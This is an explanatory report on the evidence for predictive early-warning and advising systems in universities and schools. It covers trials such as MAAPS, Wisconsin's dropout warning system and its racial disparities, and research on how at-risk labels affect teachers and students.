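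Susnjak and his co-authors matched each supported student with up to two unsupported students in the same programme, rather than assigning support at random. The matched students had similar marks and backgrounds, and nearly the same predicted chance of success just before the supported student was contacted. Using a recent prediction matters because some students stop studying without telling the university. Staff are unlikely to have reached these students, so including them in the comparison group would make the support look more effective than it was.

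Supported students failed 0.78 fewer courses in the year they got help, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 1.34 fewer. They also passed more courses and completed more of their qualification, but those differences could be due to chance. The researchers calculate that a hidden difference between the groups could explain the drop in failures only if it made some students at least two and a half times as likely to be contacted.

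Another of their figures casts doubt on how well the students were matched, however. By the end of the same year, the supported students had failed 3.6 fewer courses than their matches over their whole time at university. Help in one year cannot remove failures from earlier years, and only 78 students got support in more than one year. Most of the gap, about 2.8 courses, therefore seems to have existed before anyone phoned the students. If the supported students already had better records, some of their later improvement may come from that difference rather than from the support. The study is weak evidence that the support worked, but it is a good reason to run a randomised trial at Massey.

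### MAAPS

The biggest American test of predictive advising began in 2016 at 11 large public universities. Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success, or MAAPS, gave students an adviser who usually had 150 students or fewer, regular degree planning, and quick contact when an alert showed that they were going off track. The students came from low-income families or were the first in their families to go to college. *MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) followed 10,037 of them for six years. The experiment had randomly assigned about half of them to receive the programme on top of their university's normal advising.

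| | Graduated, normal advising | Graduated, MAAPS |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 universities | 70% | 70% |
| University of California, Riverside | 78% | 77% |
| Georgia State University | 61% | 68% |
| Black students at Georgia State | 55% | 70% |
| Other students at Georgia State | 68% | 69% |

The programme had no measurable effect across the whole sample. At Riverside, students in the programme were 5 percentage points less likely to have graduated or still be enrolled, mostly because of a small difference in enrolment in one term. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the follow-up, judged the study sound and its findings valid in its review, *Long-term follow-up of a randomized controlled trial*.

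*Proactive Advising*, by the University Innovation Alliance, the group of universities behind the project, reports that five campuses had positive results after three years, and that the results were statistically significant at the three that delivered the project most faithfully. But by the sixth year, only Georgia State had a significant gain in graduation.

Rossman and colleagues blame much of the failure on how the programme was delivered. At eight universities, students kept their usual departmental adviser when they got a MAAPS adviser. Some departmental advisers questioned why the MAAPS advisers were needed, and some students were confused about whom to see. A few universities had no working alert system in the first half of the programme. Others had one that didn't send alerts, so advisers had to search the data for students in trouble. At four universities, between a third and a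 half of the students had not met their MAAPS adviser in person after two years. Ten of the eleven universities also stopped the programme after three years, and the pandemic disrupted the last part of the follow-up.

These faults are real, but they are typical when large institutions take on new software and staff. A university considering a similar system should start by expecting the average result, unless it has reason to think it resembles Georgia State.

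### Georgia State University

Most defenders of predictive advising cite Georgia State University in Atlanta. By the university's own figures, its six-year graduation rate rose from 32% in 2003 to 54% in 2014, a large gain for a university with many low-income students. It began using predictive alerts in 2012, when the rate was already about 50%, so the alerts cannot explain most of the rise.

The university also started giving small grants to students who were about to lose their places over modest unpaid bills. It put first-year students into groups that took their classes together, and paid students who had done well in difficult courses to tutor others. Along with the alerts, it hired 42 more advisers, which cut the number of students per adviser from more than 700 to about 300. The graduation rate alone can't show how much of the gain came from each change, and any of them might have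 helped without a prediction.

Timothy Renick, who designed the approach, described the advising problem in a 2018 presentation as the "murky middle", meaning students whose marks are neither good enough to be safe nor bad enough to alarm anyone (Renick and Alamuddin, 2018, in *Implementing and Evaluating a Large Multi-Institution Proactive Advising Intervention*). This is a reason to look beyond the highest-risk students, and it is consistent with the experiment on reminders.

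In July 2026 Renick described the current system to The EDU Ledger. It produces more than 100,000 alerts a year. Each goes to the student's adviser, who decides whether to phone, arrange a meeting, send a text or just send a routine email. The scores use data that the university has always collected, such as marks, credit hours, choice of major and eligibility for financial aid. They do not use race, postcode or campus behaviour, and Renick said the university never uses the scores to keep students out of competitive subjects such as nursing. In quieter weeks of term, advisers also run what he calls campaigns, in which they work through a list of students, such as those most likely to run out of aid before they finish their degrees.

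The MAAPS trial is better evidence than the historical trend, because it compared Georgia State students with each other. The 7-point gain in graduation has a p-value of 0.018. With 11 universities in the trial, there would be roughly a one-in-ten chance of at least one gain with a p-value that low even if the programme had no effect anywhere. But the gain is probably real, because an effect was more likely at Georgia State than at the other universities. It had invented the approach, already ran its advising from one central office, and was the only university to keep the programme going for six years.

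The reasons for the gains at Georgia State are less certain. Its MAAPS advisers did not contact students more often than advisers elsewhere, and Rossman and his co-authors credit the quality of the university's alerts and support services. They suggest that Black students gained most partly because they had more contact with advisers, but the difference was only about 10% (an average of 23.3 interactions over four years, against 21.2). That seems too little to explain a gain of 15 points in one group and 1 point in the other. They found no sign that advising had steered Black students out of science, since Black students at Georgia State were as likely as others to be studying science or a related subject.

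The trial also did not compare alerts with no alerts. Students in the comparison group attended the same university, which already had years of experience with proactive advising, and their advisers probably received alerts too. The trial added an adviser with fewer students and more time for planning. It may therefore be stronger evidence for good advising than for prediction.

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, looked more closely at what the advisers contributed. The researchers, two of whom work at Georgia State, had logs of 5,269 meetings held by the five MAAPS advisers. In these logs, the advisers ticked which of 20 actions they had taken, such as correcting a schedule or sending a student to career counselling. The researchers also read 1,888 written comments.

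Their test compares students whose official records look alike. If advisers chose actions from the records alone and career counselling had no effect, then among these students, being sent to counselling should be unrelated to later results. For five of the actions, the choice was related to later marks or enrolment even after the researchers accounted for the recorded data. Those five made up about two-thirds of all the actions advisers took. In their comments, advisers mentioned money problems, career plans and personal circumstances that were not recorded in any database.

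Schechtman and colleagues note that this pattern is a necessary condition for expert judgement but doesn't prove it, since it would also appear if an action simply helped everybody who received it. They also could not obtain the risk predictions that the advisers had seen, so they could not measure the software's contribution. Still, the result suggests that a university may not match Georgia State's results by adopting its software alone. A university can copy the software to any number of campuses at little cost, but it has to hire and train the advisers.

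### Wrong students, weak help or ignored alerts

A trial may have a disappointing result because it reached the wrong students, because the help they got was too weak, or because staff did not act on the alerts. Developers tend to blame the staff, while critics tend to blame the choice of students. It matters which explanation is right because the remedies are quite different.

The experiment on reminders is the clearest evidence that choosing students by risk can pick the wrong ones. It is harder to show that this explains the null results elsewhere. MAAPS chose its students by family background and used alerts mainly to decide when to contact them. In Amsterdam the predictions were accurate, so bad forecasts don't explain the null result, but the students at most risk may not have been the ones counselling could help. The same may be true in Wisconsin, where *Bridging Prediction and Intervention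 Problems in Social Systems* reports weak or null estimates of the effect of dropout warnings.

Weak help is the better-supported explanation. The early warning schools in the Midwest offered no more help than the other schools did, and the Amsterdam counsellors received information but no recommendations for using it. More intensive help has done better, with or without a risk score. The Dutch coaches cut dropout by 7 points in a year. Arnold Ventures' *Positive impacts on bachelor's degree receipt in a randomized controlled trial* reports on Bottom Line, which gives low-income students one-to-one guidance on getting into and completing college. After six years, 55% of its students had earned a bachelor's degree, 8 points more than in the comparison group. Bottom Line admits students based on family income and a minimum high school grade average, so a programme can get such results without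 predicting who will fail.

At some of the MAAPS universities, alerts never reached staff, but staff sometimes ignore good advice that does reach them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes an earlier trial in which researchers gave randomly selected employment caseworkers a tool that recommended the training programme expected to benefit each jobseeker most. Critics ask for this kind of targeting, but the caseworkers largely disregarded the recommendations. Advisers may have good reasons to do the same, since they often have information about a student that the software lacks.

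A school district could test the three explanations separately with a better designed trial. To learn whether the risk score finds students who gain more from tutoring, it could randomly assign some schools to fill tutoring places using the score and others using a simple attendance rule. To learn whether the help works, it could give some flagged students a tutor and others only the usual phone call. To learn whether staff act on alerts, it could record when they open each one and what they do next, which would cost almost nothing. None of the trials described here compared a machine-learning list with a simple one while keeping the help the same, so none of them shows that machine learning, rather than early warnings or good advising, has prevented any failures.

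## Wisconsin's dropout warning system

Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction launched the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012 and gave public schools its machine-learning predictions for about a decade. Enough of the record is public to judge the system's accuracy, fairness and results together. In an April 2023 investigation for The Markup, Todd Feathers traced DEWS to the rejection of a $20 million grant plan. A list of at-risk students costs a state far less than those grants would, but it leaves each school to find the money for any help.

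About 90% of Wisconsin's students graduate on time, one of the highest rates in the country, but the department faced a racial gap. In 2019–20, 94% of White students and 75% of Black students graduated on time.

### From 40 inputs to three colours

DEWS scored students in grades six to nine using more than 40 inputs, all listed in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023). Some describe the student, including her attendance, test scores, suspensions, changes of school, disability, sex, race and eligibility for free or reduced-price lunch. Others describe her classmates, such as their average test scores, how many had been suspended and what share were not White. A student with no suspensions could therefore get a worse score because of her classmates' suspensions.

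Every year the department trained a new model for each grade on the five most recent groups of students whose graduation results it knew. For eighth-graders in 2020–21, it used data on students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16.

The score ran from 0 to 100 and estimated the student's chance of graduating within four years of starting high school, so a low score was bad. Each score had a margin of error, about 3 points for most students. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explains how a cut-off of 78.5 produced three risk categories, which schools saw as colours:

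- Red, or high risk, if the score plus the margin was below 78.5.
- Yellow, or moderate risk, if 78.5 fell within the margin on either side of the score.
- Green, or low risk, if the score minus the margin was above 78.5.

With a cut-off of 78.5 and a margin of 3, a student who scored 74 was labelled red, one who scored 77 yellow and one who scored 83 green. The department chose this cut-off to put a suitable number of students in each category, and schools could use a different one.

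Staff also saw separate ratings for attendance, behaviour, changes of school and test results. Most followed simple rules. For example, a student who missed more than 20 days in a year was rated high risk for attendance. These ratings gave a counsellor a better idea of where to start than the overall colour did.

The main users were high school counsellors, who used the scores to decide which incoming ninth-graders to look at first. Between 2018 and 2021, about two-thirds of districts logged in at least once a year. Larger districts did so more often. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that teachers in small rural schools already knew their students well enough without the scores.

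### Three wrong flags in four

In PBS Wisconsin's *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System* (2023), Feathers said that DEWS was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time. When it predicted that a student would graduate on time, it was right 97% of the time. DEWS usually flags roughly 15% of students.

| | Do not graduate on time | Graduate on time | Total |
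|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 39 | 111 (false alarms) | 150 |
| Not flagged | 25 (missed students) | 825 | 850 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

This table is only approximate because its figures come from different datasets. Perdomo and colleagues provide a check based on a single dataset, the records of about 215,000 students whom DEWS scored in eighth grade. Out of every 1,000 students, DEWS labeled about 110 red, and 33 of them did not graduate on time. It labeled another 60 yellow, of whom 10 did not graduate on time, and 830 green, of whom 25 did not. About seven in ten red labels were therefore wrong.

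Defenders of the system can cite the same numbers. In the table, a flagged student is about nine times as likely as an unflagged one to miss graduating on time (26% against 3%). Perdomo and colleagues calculated an AUC of 0.80, which is good for a forecast made four years ahead, though lower than the 0.86 estimated in earlier work on DEWS. Since only about 6% of the students in the table fail to graduate on time, even a model that ranks students well will raise many false alarms.

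Jared Knowles, who designed DEWS and described it in *Of Needles and Haystacks* (2015), deliberately accepted 25 false alarms for each dropout found. At that ratio, a school should flag any student whose risk is above 1 in 26, or about 4%. The red label was much more selective. It raised about three false alarms for each non-graduate it caught, and it left out the yellow students, 17% of whom also failed to graduate on time. A ratio of 25 to 1 is reasonable if a flag leads to a friendly conversation, but far too high if it leads teachers to expect less of a student.

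### The state's equity analysis

The department examined DEWS for racial gaps in 2021 and found that its false-alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students and 18 points higher for Hispanic students than for White students. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) summarises the reporting that made these results public.

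The 42-point gap the department found between Black and White students does not fit the other figures if it is read as a difference in the share of flags that were wrong. Feathers's statement to PBS Wisconsin, taken literally, implies that reading, because he said DEWS was wrong more often when it predicted that Black and Hispanic students would not graduate. About 74% of all flags were wrong, so a 42-point gap would put the share for Black students well above 74%. Only 75% of Black students graduate on time. Flagged Black students would then have been more likely to graduate than Black students in general, and the model would have done worse than choosing students at random.

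The other measure, the share of successful students who were flagged, fits the reported gaps well. In the table above, it is 111 out of 936, or 12%. *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), an essay in The Markup by two Black high school students, reports that Black students make up 9% of Wisconsin's public school students. About an eighth of the state's public school students are Hispanic. Rates of roughly 6% for White students, 24% for Hispanic students and 48% for Black students would produce both the reported gaps and the overall 12%. So the department almost certainly used this measure for its false-alarm rate, and DEWS probably flagged nearly half of the Black students who went on to graduate on time.

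Perdomo and colleagues found an error that seems to run in the opposite direction. DEWS understated most students' chances of graduating, and White students' chances the most. White students who scored about 35 had an 80% on-time graduation rate, the same as non-White students who scored about 60. A school that worked up from the lowest score would therefore have reached White students before non-White students who were equally likely to graduate. It would likewise have reached better-off students before poorer ones, and students without disabilities before those with them.

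According to the department's guidance, a score of 60 meant that 60% of similar past students had graduated on time. For non-White students with that score, the actual rate was about 80%.

Both findings can be true because they compare different students, and fairness tests that do so can give conflicting results. The figures below are invented but based on the real graduation rates.

| | White | Black |
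|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Do not graduate on time | 60 | 250 |
| Flagged | 76 | 560 |
| False alarms | 56 | 360 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 74% | 64% |
| False-alarm rate | 6% | 48% |

A flag is more likely to be wrong for a White student than for a Black student, because the scores underestimate White students' chances of graduating. But a Black student who goes on to graduate is eight times as likely to be flagged as a White student who does, because far more Black students have records like those of earlier students who didn't graduate.

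Perdomo and colleagues want institutions to correct such differences when they train their models. In Wisconsin, that would have meant raising White students' scores the most. Non-White students would have moved up the queue for help, but fewer White students would have been labeled red, so the gap in false-alarm rates would have grown. The department would have had to decide whether it cared more about who got help or who was labeled red.

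### Whether the red label raised graduation rates

The department did not assign the labels at random, so comparing red students with green ones would mostly show that red students were already at higher risk. Perdomo and colleagues used regression discontinuity, which compares students just on either side of a cut-off. With a margin of 3, a student with a score of 75.4 was red and one with 75.6 was yellow. Such students are nearly identical apart from the label, so if the red ones graduate more often, the label is probably the reason.

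The method fits a straight line to the graduation rates on each side of the cut-off and measures the jump between the two lines where they meet it:

G = α + γd + τR + βdR

- G is the expected share of students who graduate on time.
- d is the distance from the cut-off, measured from the score plus its margin.
- R is 1 for red students and 0 for yellow ones.
- α is the graduation rate of yellow students right at the cut-off.
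- γ is the slope of the line for yellow students, and β lets the line for red students have a different slope.
- τ is the jump, which is the estimated effect of being red and not yellow.

The researchers' main estimate used students within one point of the cut-off, in districts that had logged in at least once a year. They repeated it with narrower and wider ranges.

| Labels compared | Range | Students | Effect on graduating on time (points) | 95% confidence interval |
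|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and yellow | 1 point | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Red and yellow | Half a point | 952 | +5.7 | −4.0 to +15.5 |
| Red and yellow | 2 points | 3,461 | +2.4 | −2.5 to +7.3 |
| Yellow and green | 1 point | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to +7.1 |

The method fails if someone moves scores across the cut-off or if the students on the two sides differ in other ways. Perdomo and colleagues checked for both problems and found that scores did not bunch on either side and that the two groups were similar in attendance, race, poverty and disability.

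An effect of 5 points would be large, about the gap in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, and if every red student gained that much, about 340 more would graduate on time each year. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction reported about 6,000 dropouts a year in its 2015 fact sheet, *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*. But the interval also includes no effect and a small harm, and the estimate halves when the range doubles. For non-White students, whom the department especially wanted to help, the estimate was only 1.8 points, with an even wider interval.

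News coverage in spring 2023 treated an early version of this study as proof of failure. Feathers told PBS Wisconsin that the data showed no impact on graduation rates. That claim was too strong, because the study could not rule out effects ranging from a 2-point loss to a 12-point gain. Perdomo and colleagues revised the paper in September 2023 to say that DEWS may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but that they could not reliably rule out no benefit. They kept that wording when they published the paper in 2025.

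The estimate suggests that most red flags were wrong, even if some apparent false alarms were students who graduated because a warning got them help. About 70 of every 100 students labeled red graduated on time. If the label had raised the graduation rate of all red students by 12 percentage points, the top of the interval, about 58 would have graduated without it.

Regression discontinuity, however, measures the effect on borderline students, with scores of about 75, and not on a student with a score of 30. It also compares students labelled red with those labelled yellow in schools that had the list, so it misses any way the list helped all students, for instance by prompting a school to hire a second counsellor. If counsellors looked at the scores themselves, or used their own cut-off, they would have treated students with scores of 75.4 and 75.6 alike, and the method would show no jump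 even if DEWS was helping.

Perdomo and colleagues therefore ran a second test. If the warnings changed what happened to students, a model given both the warnings and the records behind them should predict graduation better than a model given only the records. The two models did about equally well, with AUCs of 0.863 and 0.862. This is weak evidence that the warnings had no effect, because they were almost completely determined by the records and so added little information.

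### Targeting schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether a state needs a score for each student. They trained two models on about 160,000 past eighth-graders and tested them on 40,000 others. One model used all the data, and the other used only facts about a student's surroundings, such as the size of her year group, its average test scores, and her district's spending and household incomes. Each model then flagged the 11% of students with the highest predicted risk, the same share that DEWS labelled red.

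| | All data | School and district data only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Male | 63% | 52.5% |
| Attendance | 88% | 91% |
| Test scores, in standard deviations below average | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The second list was slightly less accurate, but the researchers argue that it would have prevented just as many failures:

1. Suppose that help raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 points, as long as the chance was not already above 95%.
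2. Nearly all the students on both lists have a chance well below 95%.
3. So helping 1,000 students from either list produces 50 more graduates.
4. The school and district list needs less data and is easier to explain. It also suits kinds of help that go to whole schools, such as smaller classes.

The argument holds in Wisconsin because its school districts are so segregated by income and race. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the students who leave without a diploma. At those five schools, more than two-thirds of students are Black or Hispanic, and over 90% qualify for free or reduced-price lunch. Perdomo and colleagues think the result may hold in similar states, such as Minnesota or Illinois, but caution against applying it to places as different as New York City.

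García Mathewson's *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* quotes Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union, who favours data about whole groups wherever they serve the purpose because they also protect students' privacy and civil rights. A state that targets schools still relies on other students' results, and its data still include the share of students who are not White, but it gives money to a school instead of putting a red mark beside a child's name.

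The first step of this argument is weak because it assumes that everyone gains equally from help. If that were true, a state could do just as well by holding a lottery among all students whose chance of graduating on time is below 95%. Help may instead prevent a fixed share of failures, say one in five. Helping 1,000 students from the list based on all the data, 390 of whom would otherwise fail to graduate on time, would then prevent 78 failures. Helping 1,000 from the school and district list, which contains 320 such students, would prevent 64. Perdomo and colleagues found no sign that effects differed between groups of students, but their groups were too small to reveal any but very large differences. They also suggest that students on the school and district list might respond better to help because they are closer to graduating. The New York experiment on reminders gives this some support,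 but nobody has tested it in Wisconsin.

Targeting schools also misses struggling students in other schools. One in ten students in the test group was not on the school and district list even though the fuller model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating on time. That is almost as many students as were on the list. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these students attend better-resourced schools with fewer students in difficulty, where staff have more time for each one. This is probably true in wealthy suburbs, but quiet students in average schools may still go unnoticed.

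A school that receives extra money also has to decide which students should get a mentor. It could use a simple rule based on absences and failed courses, as Pittsburgh's schools did. The best use of these findings seems to be to give schools money based on school data and then choose students by a rule that staff understand, though this approach needs a trial.

### The department's defence, and the end of DEWS

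The department told PBS Wisconsin that DEWS used the past to predict the future "in order to change course in the present". A spokeswoman agreed that people should worry about how labels affect students, but said the label was meant to give students access to help. "I wish we didn't need a label to open those doors," she said. In its guidance, the department also told schools to treat the score as a starting point and combine it with more recent local information.

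Knowles defends his approach in *On Early Warning Systems in Education* by arguing that simple indicators often identify only the obvious cases, whom schools are already helping, and that a more complex model can find likely dropouts who have not yet drawn attention. Clune and Knowles (2016) offer some evidence that DEWS picked different students, reporting in *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools* that its lists did not always match those that schools drew up themselves. Learning which list was better would have required following the students who appeared on only one of them.

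Knowles also writes that a warning system alone will not improve outcomes and only gives schools more time to act. Clune and Knowles describe an unpublished study of middle school principals, which found that the link between DEWS and help for students was not as strong as it could be. The state gave schools the list practically free, along with a guide and some training, but it had no money to reward schools for acting on the list and no power to make them act. Whether a flagged student got help therefore depended on whether her school was willing and able to act. The main weakness in the department's defence is that it justified the label as a way to get students help but could not ensure that their schools would offer any. The students whom The Markup interviewed were surprised to learn that DEWS existed.

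In September 2023 a spokesman for the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told García Mathewson that the department had heard concerns about its early warning systems for some time and was considering changes. A few weeks later it withdrew the data. A notice still on its website in August 2026 says that the DEWS scores have been unavailable since 12 October 2023, along with those of a sister system that predicted readiness for college and careers. The notice gives no reason, but says that the department is evaluating the future of both systems and that districts should use their own data to prevent dropouts.

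## What being labelled at risk does to students

Wisconsin's education department defended the red label as a way to get students help. Critics reply that a label can do damage of its own, including to the many flagged students who were never going to drop out. A prediction can harm a student in four ways:

- Her teachers may expect less of her and teach her accordingly.
- She may learn of the prediction and lose confidence.
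- An adviser may steer her away from a demanding course or degree.
- Someone may use the prediction to watch her, punish her or push her out.

Researchers have run experiments on how labels affect expectations and confidence, but they usually used test results or diagnoses rather than risk scores. The evidence on steering is mostly testimony. The evidence on punishment comes from two scandals that journalists exposed, neither of which involved machine learning.

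### Lower expectations

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that people make true by acting on it. His example was a sound bank that fails because customers hear a rumour of trouble and withdraw their money. A risk score could work in the same way:

1. A teacher sees that the system has flagged a student.
2. She expects less of him than she otherwise would.
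3. She teaches him differently, perhaps by asking him easier questions or giving her time to others.
4. He learns less and fails a course that he would have passed.

The chain breaks if the teacher ignores the flag, already thought the same of the student, or responds by giving him more time.

In *Lost in Translation* (2022), an interview study of researchers in educational machine learning, one professor says that a teacher might give her limited time to students whom the model does not expect to fail. This is the professor's opinion, but something similar has happened in job counselling. Caseworkers who received predictions of how long jobseekers would stay unemployed shifted effort towards people who already had good prospects, although the aim was to give more support to those at risk.

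The classic classroom experiment on teachers' expectations is Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson's *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968). They gave an intelligence test at a Californian elementary school and told the teachers that it had picked out about a fifth of the children as likely to make rapid progress, but they had chosen those children at random. Eight months later, the chosen children had gained about 12 IQ points on average and their classmates about 8. Nearly all of the difference came from the two youngest grades.

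Critics questioned the measurements, including the psychologist Robert Thorndike, who pointed out that one class had started with an average reasoning IQ of 31. That figure was absurd for an ordinary school, so the class's later gains meant little. Other researchers repeated the experiment with mixed results. In 1984 Stephen Raudenbush reviewed 18 such experiments and found that false information about pupils had a clear effect when teachers had known them for two weeks or less, and almost none when teachers had known them longer.

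In 2005, Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed the research and concluded that self-fulfilling prophecies do occur in classrooms but are usually small, and that teachers' expectations predict results mainly because they are accurate. Economists later compared students whose teachers disagreed about them, using the American survey that asked two teachers about each student. They estimated that when a teacher rates a student's chance of finishing college 10% higher, this raises the actual chance by about 1.2%.

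Rosenthal and Jacobson raised teachers' expectations, whereas an at-risk flag would lower them. Few researchers would tell a teacher that a capable child is likely to fail, so there is little direct evidence on lowered expectations. The closest evidence comes from experiments on diagnoses. Across 60 of them, people judged a child more harshly after reading that the child had a diagnosis such as a learning disability. The effect was three times as strong as the average when they knew nothing else about the child. These experiments measured people's opinions of children, not how much the children later learned.

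A flag is therefore probably most harmful when the person who sees it does not yet know the student. In Wisconsin, counsellors used colour-coded flags to look over incoming ninth-graders they did not yet know.

*Is the Academic Performance of Schoolchildren Linked to the Expectations of Their Teachers?* (Yusupova, Kapuza and Kardanova, 2022) reports on a Russian trial that tested labels on teachers who knew their pupils, with 4,460 first-graders in 188 schools. All the teachers received their pupils' results on tests of reading, mathematics and behaviour. Teachers in a random half of the schools also learned which of four groups each child belonged to, such as "basic" in academic skills and "developing" in social ones. The children's achievement at the next test did not differ between the two groups of schools. Early results from the trial, published as *The Promises and Perils of Diagnostic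 Labels* (2021), also show that teachers gave more time to weaker pupils, the opposite of what a self-fulfilling prophecy would require.

This is good evidence that a mild, accurate label does little harm when it comes with advice on how to teach each group. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a red mark, because the teachers had already taught the children for two or three months when they received the labels, and the researchers had worded them gently.

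### Educators who see an algorithm's score

Only a few experiments have tested how educators use a score from an algorithm. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) showed admissions officers at a selective American university a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, based on the applicant's estimated chance of admission. They built two similarly accurate models that gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, and chose at random which model's score to show for each of 19,545 applications.

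Showing the higher of the two scores did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed widely. Officers apparently relied on the rest of the file. But they had essays and recommendation letters to read, while a counsellor working through a list of several hundred names has much less information about each student. Every officer in the experiment saw a score, so it can't show whether seeing one changed how they worked.

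Teachers seem more willing to accept an algorithm's judgement when it is harsh. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. Some saw work worth 8 and others saw work worth 2. The researchers told a random half that a colleague had marked it and the rest that an AI system had.

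When a mark was too low, teachers who believed an AI had given it ended up about 1.6 points from the correct mark on average, compared with about 1.4 points for those who believed a colleague had given it. The researchers' regression puts the increase at 22%. When the mark was too high, the supposed source made no detectable difference. These were marks on finished work rather than forecasts, and the teachers could see which answers were correct. Wrongly labelling a student at risk is also an unduly harsh judgement, but a teacher has no answer sheet with which to correct it.

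### How acting on a prediction changes its apparent accuracy

If being labelled at risk makes students more likely to fail, the label can make the model's predictions look accurate. Suppose a model gives each of 100 flagged students a 30% risk of failing, and the school later finds that 30 failed. The predictions would look accurate even if some of those students failed because they were flagged.

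| What the flag does | Predicted to fail | Would fail without the flag | Fail in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Lowers teachers' expectations | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Brings good tutoring | 30 | 30 | 18 |

In the second row, the model was wrong about these students and the flag caused ten failures, yet the model looks perfectly calibrated because the school's records are identical to those of a school where the flag had no effect. In the third row, the model was right and tutoring saved 12 students, but 82 of the 100 flags look like false alarms. If Wisconsin had prevented every failure it predicted, its warnings would have looked useless.

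If the school retrains its model on these records, the distortion can pass into the new model. A model trained on the second row will estimate the natural risk of such students at 30% and flag them again. One trained on the third row will estimate their risk at 18%. If the threshold is 25%, the school will stop flagging them, they will lose their tutors, and 30 in every 100 will fail again.

Wisconsin retrained its models every year, so the later ones learned partly from students whose schools had already been receiving the warnings. This could have distorted the scores if the red label had any effect, but the estimate of that effect was too imprecise to tell whether it did.

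A school can limit the problem by recording who received help and by withholding the flag from a few students chosen at random. Withholding help from a student in obvious trouble would be hard to justify, so the school could choose only from students close to the threshold, where it is least sure who needs help.

### Students who learn their own prediction

Labels can affect students' decisions. In Massachusetts, students receive a score on the state mathematics test and a label such as "Proficient" or "Advanced". *How Performance Information Affects Human-Capital Investment Decisions* (Papay, Murnane and Willett, 2011) used regression discontinuity, as the Wisconsin study did, to estimate the label's effect on low-income students in urban schools. Among students near the cutoff between the two labels, being labelled "Advanced" instead of "Proficient" in tenth grade raised the share who went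 to college by 5 percentage points. Among those who had said beforehand that they did not plan to attend a four-year college, the increase was 10 points.

Those tests carried no official consequences for students, so the increase in college attendance came from how students, parents or teachers reacted to the label. Capable students just below the cutoff therefore missed out on that benefit. But the label described what students had already done, and a forecast may influence people less.

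Experiments that gave students forecasts of their performance have mostly found small effects on their results. In a randomised trial with 556 first-year university students, half received a weekly link to a dashboard with their predicted grade and chance of passing. They became more active online but did no better in the final exam of their programming course. In another experiment, a researcher gave new university students forecasts of their first-semester averages and deliberately inflated half of them. The inflated forecasts had no significant effect on grades.

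The emotional effects vary between students. Natercia Valle and her co-researchers found that a dashboard with predictions reduced students' anxiety about interpreting statistics. But students whose main aim was to avoid looking incompetent were more anxious whichever dashboard they used. In a trial at a private school chain in Pakistan, described in *Teacher Expectations*, telling pupils that their teachers expected a lot of them raised mathematics scores by 0.21 standard deviations. Reminding pupils of their past performance raised scores by 0.18, so frank information about performance can motivate students.

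The clearest evidence of harm comes from outside schoolwork. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, gave people badly wrong scores that an algorithm had supposedly calculated for them, and people's behaviour moved towards those scores. Nobody knows whether students would react the same way to a false dropout score.

### Purdue's traffic lights

Purdue University in Indiana ran Course Signals, the best-known system that showed students their own risk. The software displayed a red, yellow or green light on each student's course page, as *Contrasting Prediction Methods for Early Warning Systems at Undergraduate Level* (2016) describes. Instructors could send an email along with the light.

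Kimberly Arnold and Matthew Pistilli reported in *Course Signals at Purdue* (2012) that 69% of students who entered in 2007 and never took a Signals course were still at Purdue in their fourth year. The share was 87% among those who took at least one such course and 93% among those who took two or more. Other colleges became interested, and people widely cited the figures as proof that predictions keep students enrolled.

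In 2013 the educational technologist Mike Caulfield pointed out that the causation might run the other way, because students who stay longer take more courses and so are more likely to take one with Signals. Alfred Essa, who worked on learning software, simulated a university that gave students chocolates at random and found the same pattern.

Suppose Signals had no effect. Of 1,000 students, 300 leave after two terms and 700 stay for eight, and each term every student has a one-in-five chance of taking a course that uses Signals. The chance of having taken at least one such course is 36% (1 − 0.8²) for those who leave and 83% (1 − 0.8⁸) for those who stay, which is about 108 leavers and 583 stayers. Of the students who took a Signals course, 84% stayed, compared with 38% of the rest. Of those who took two or more, 97% stayed.

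The retention figures are therefore not evidence that Signals worked. Arnold and Pistilli also made a better comparison, finding about 10 percentage points more As and Bs in Signals courses than in earlier terms of the same courses, but instructors may also have changed their teaching when they adopted the software. In the university's surveys, 89% of students called Signals a positive experience. This suggests that a red light doesn't discourage most students, though it may still discourage a few.

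### What Wisconsin's students said

Wisconsin showed its colour-coded labels to school staff but not to students, so few students could have lost confidence by seeing a red label. Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, the two Black students from Cudahy High School who wrote about the system for The Markup, learned of it from a reporter. Townsend wrote that the state should have used such data to improve schools in poorer areas instead of labelling children. Newton argued that the words "high risk" do not motivate a student to graduate, especially one who is already struggling.

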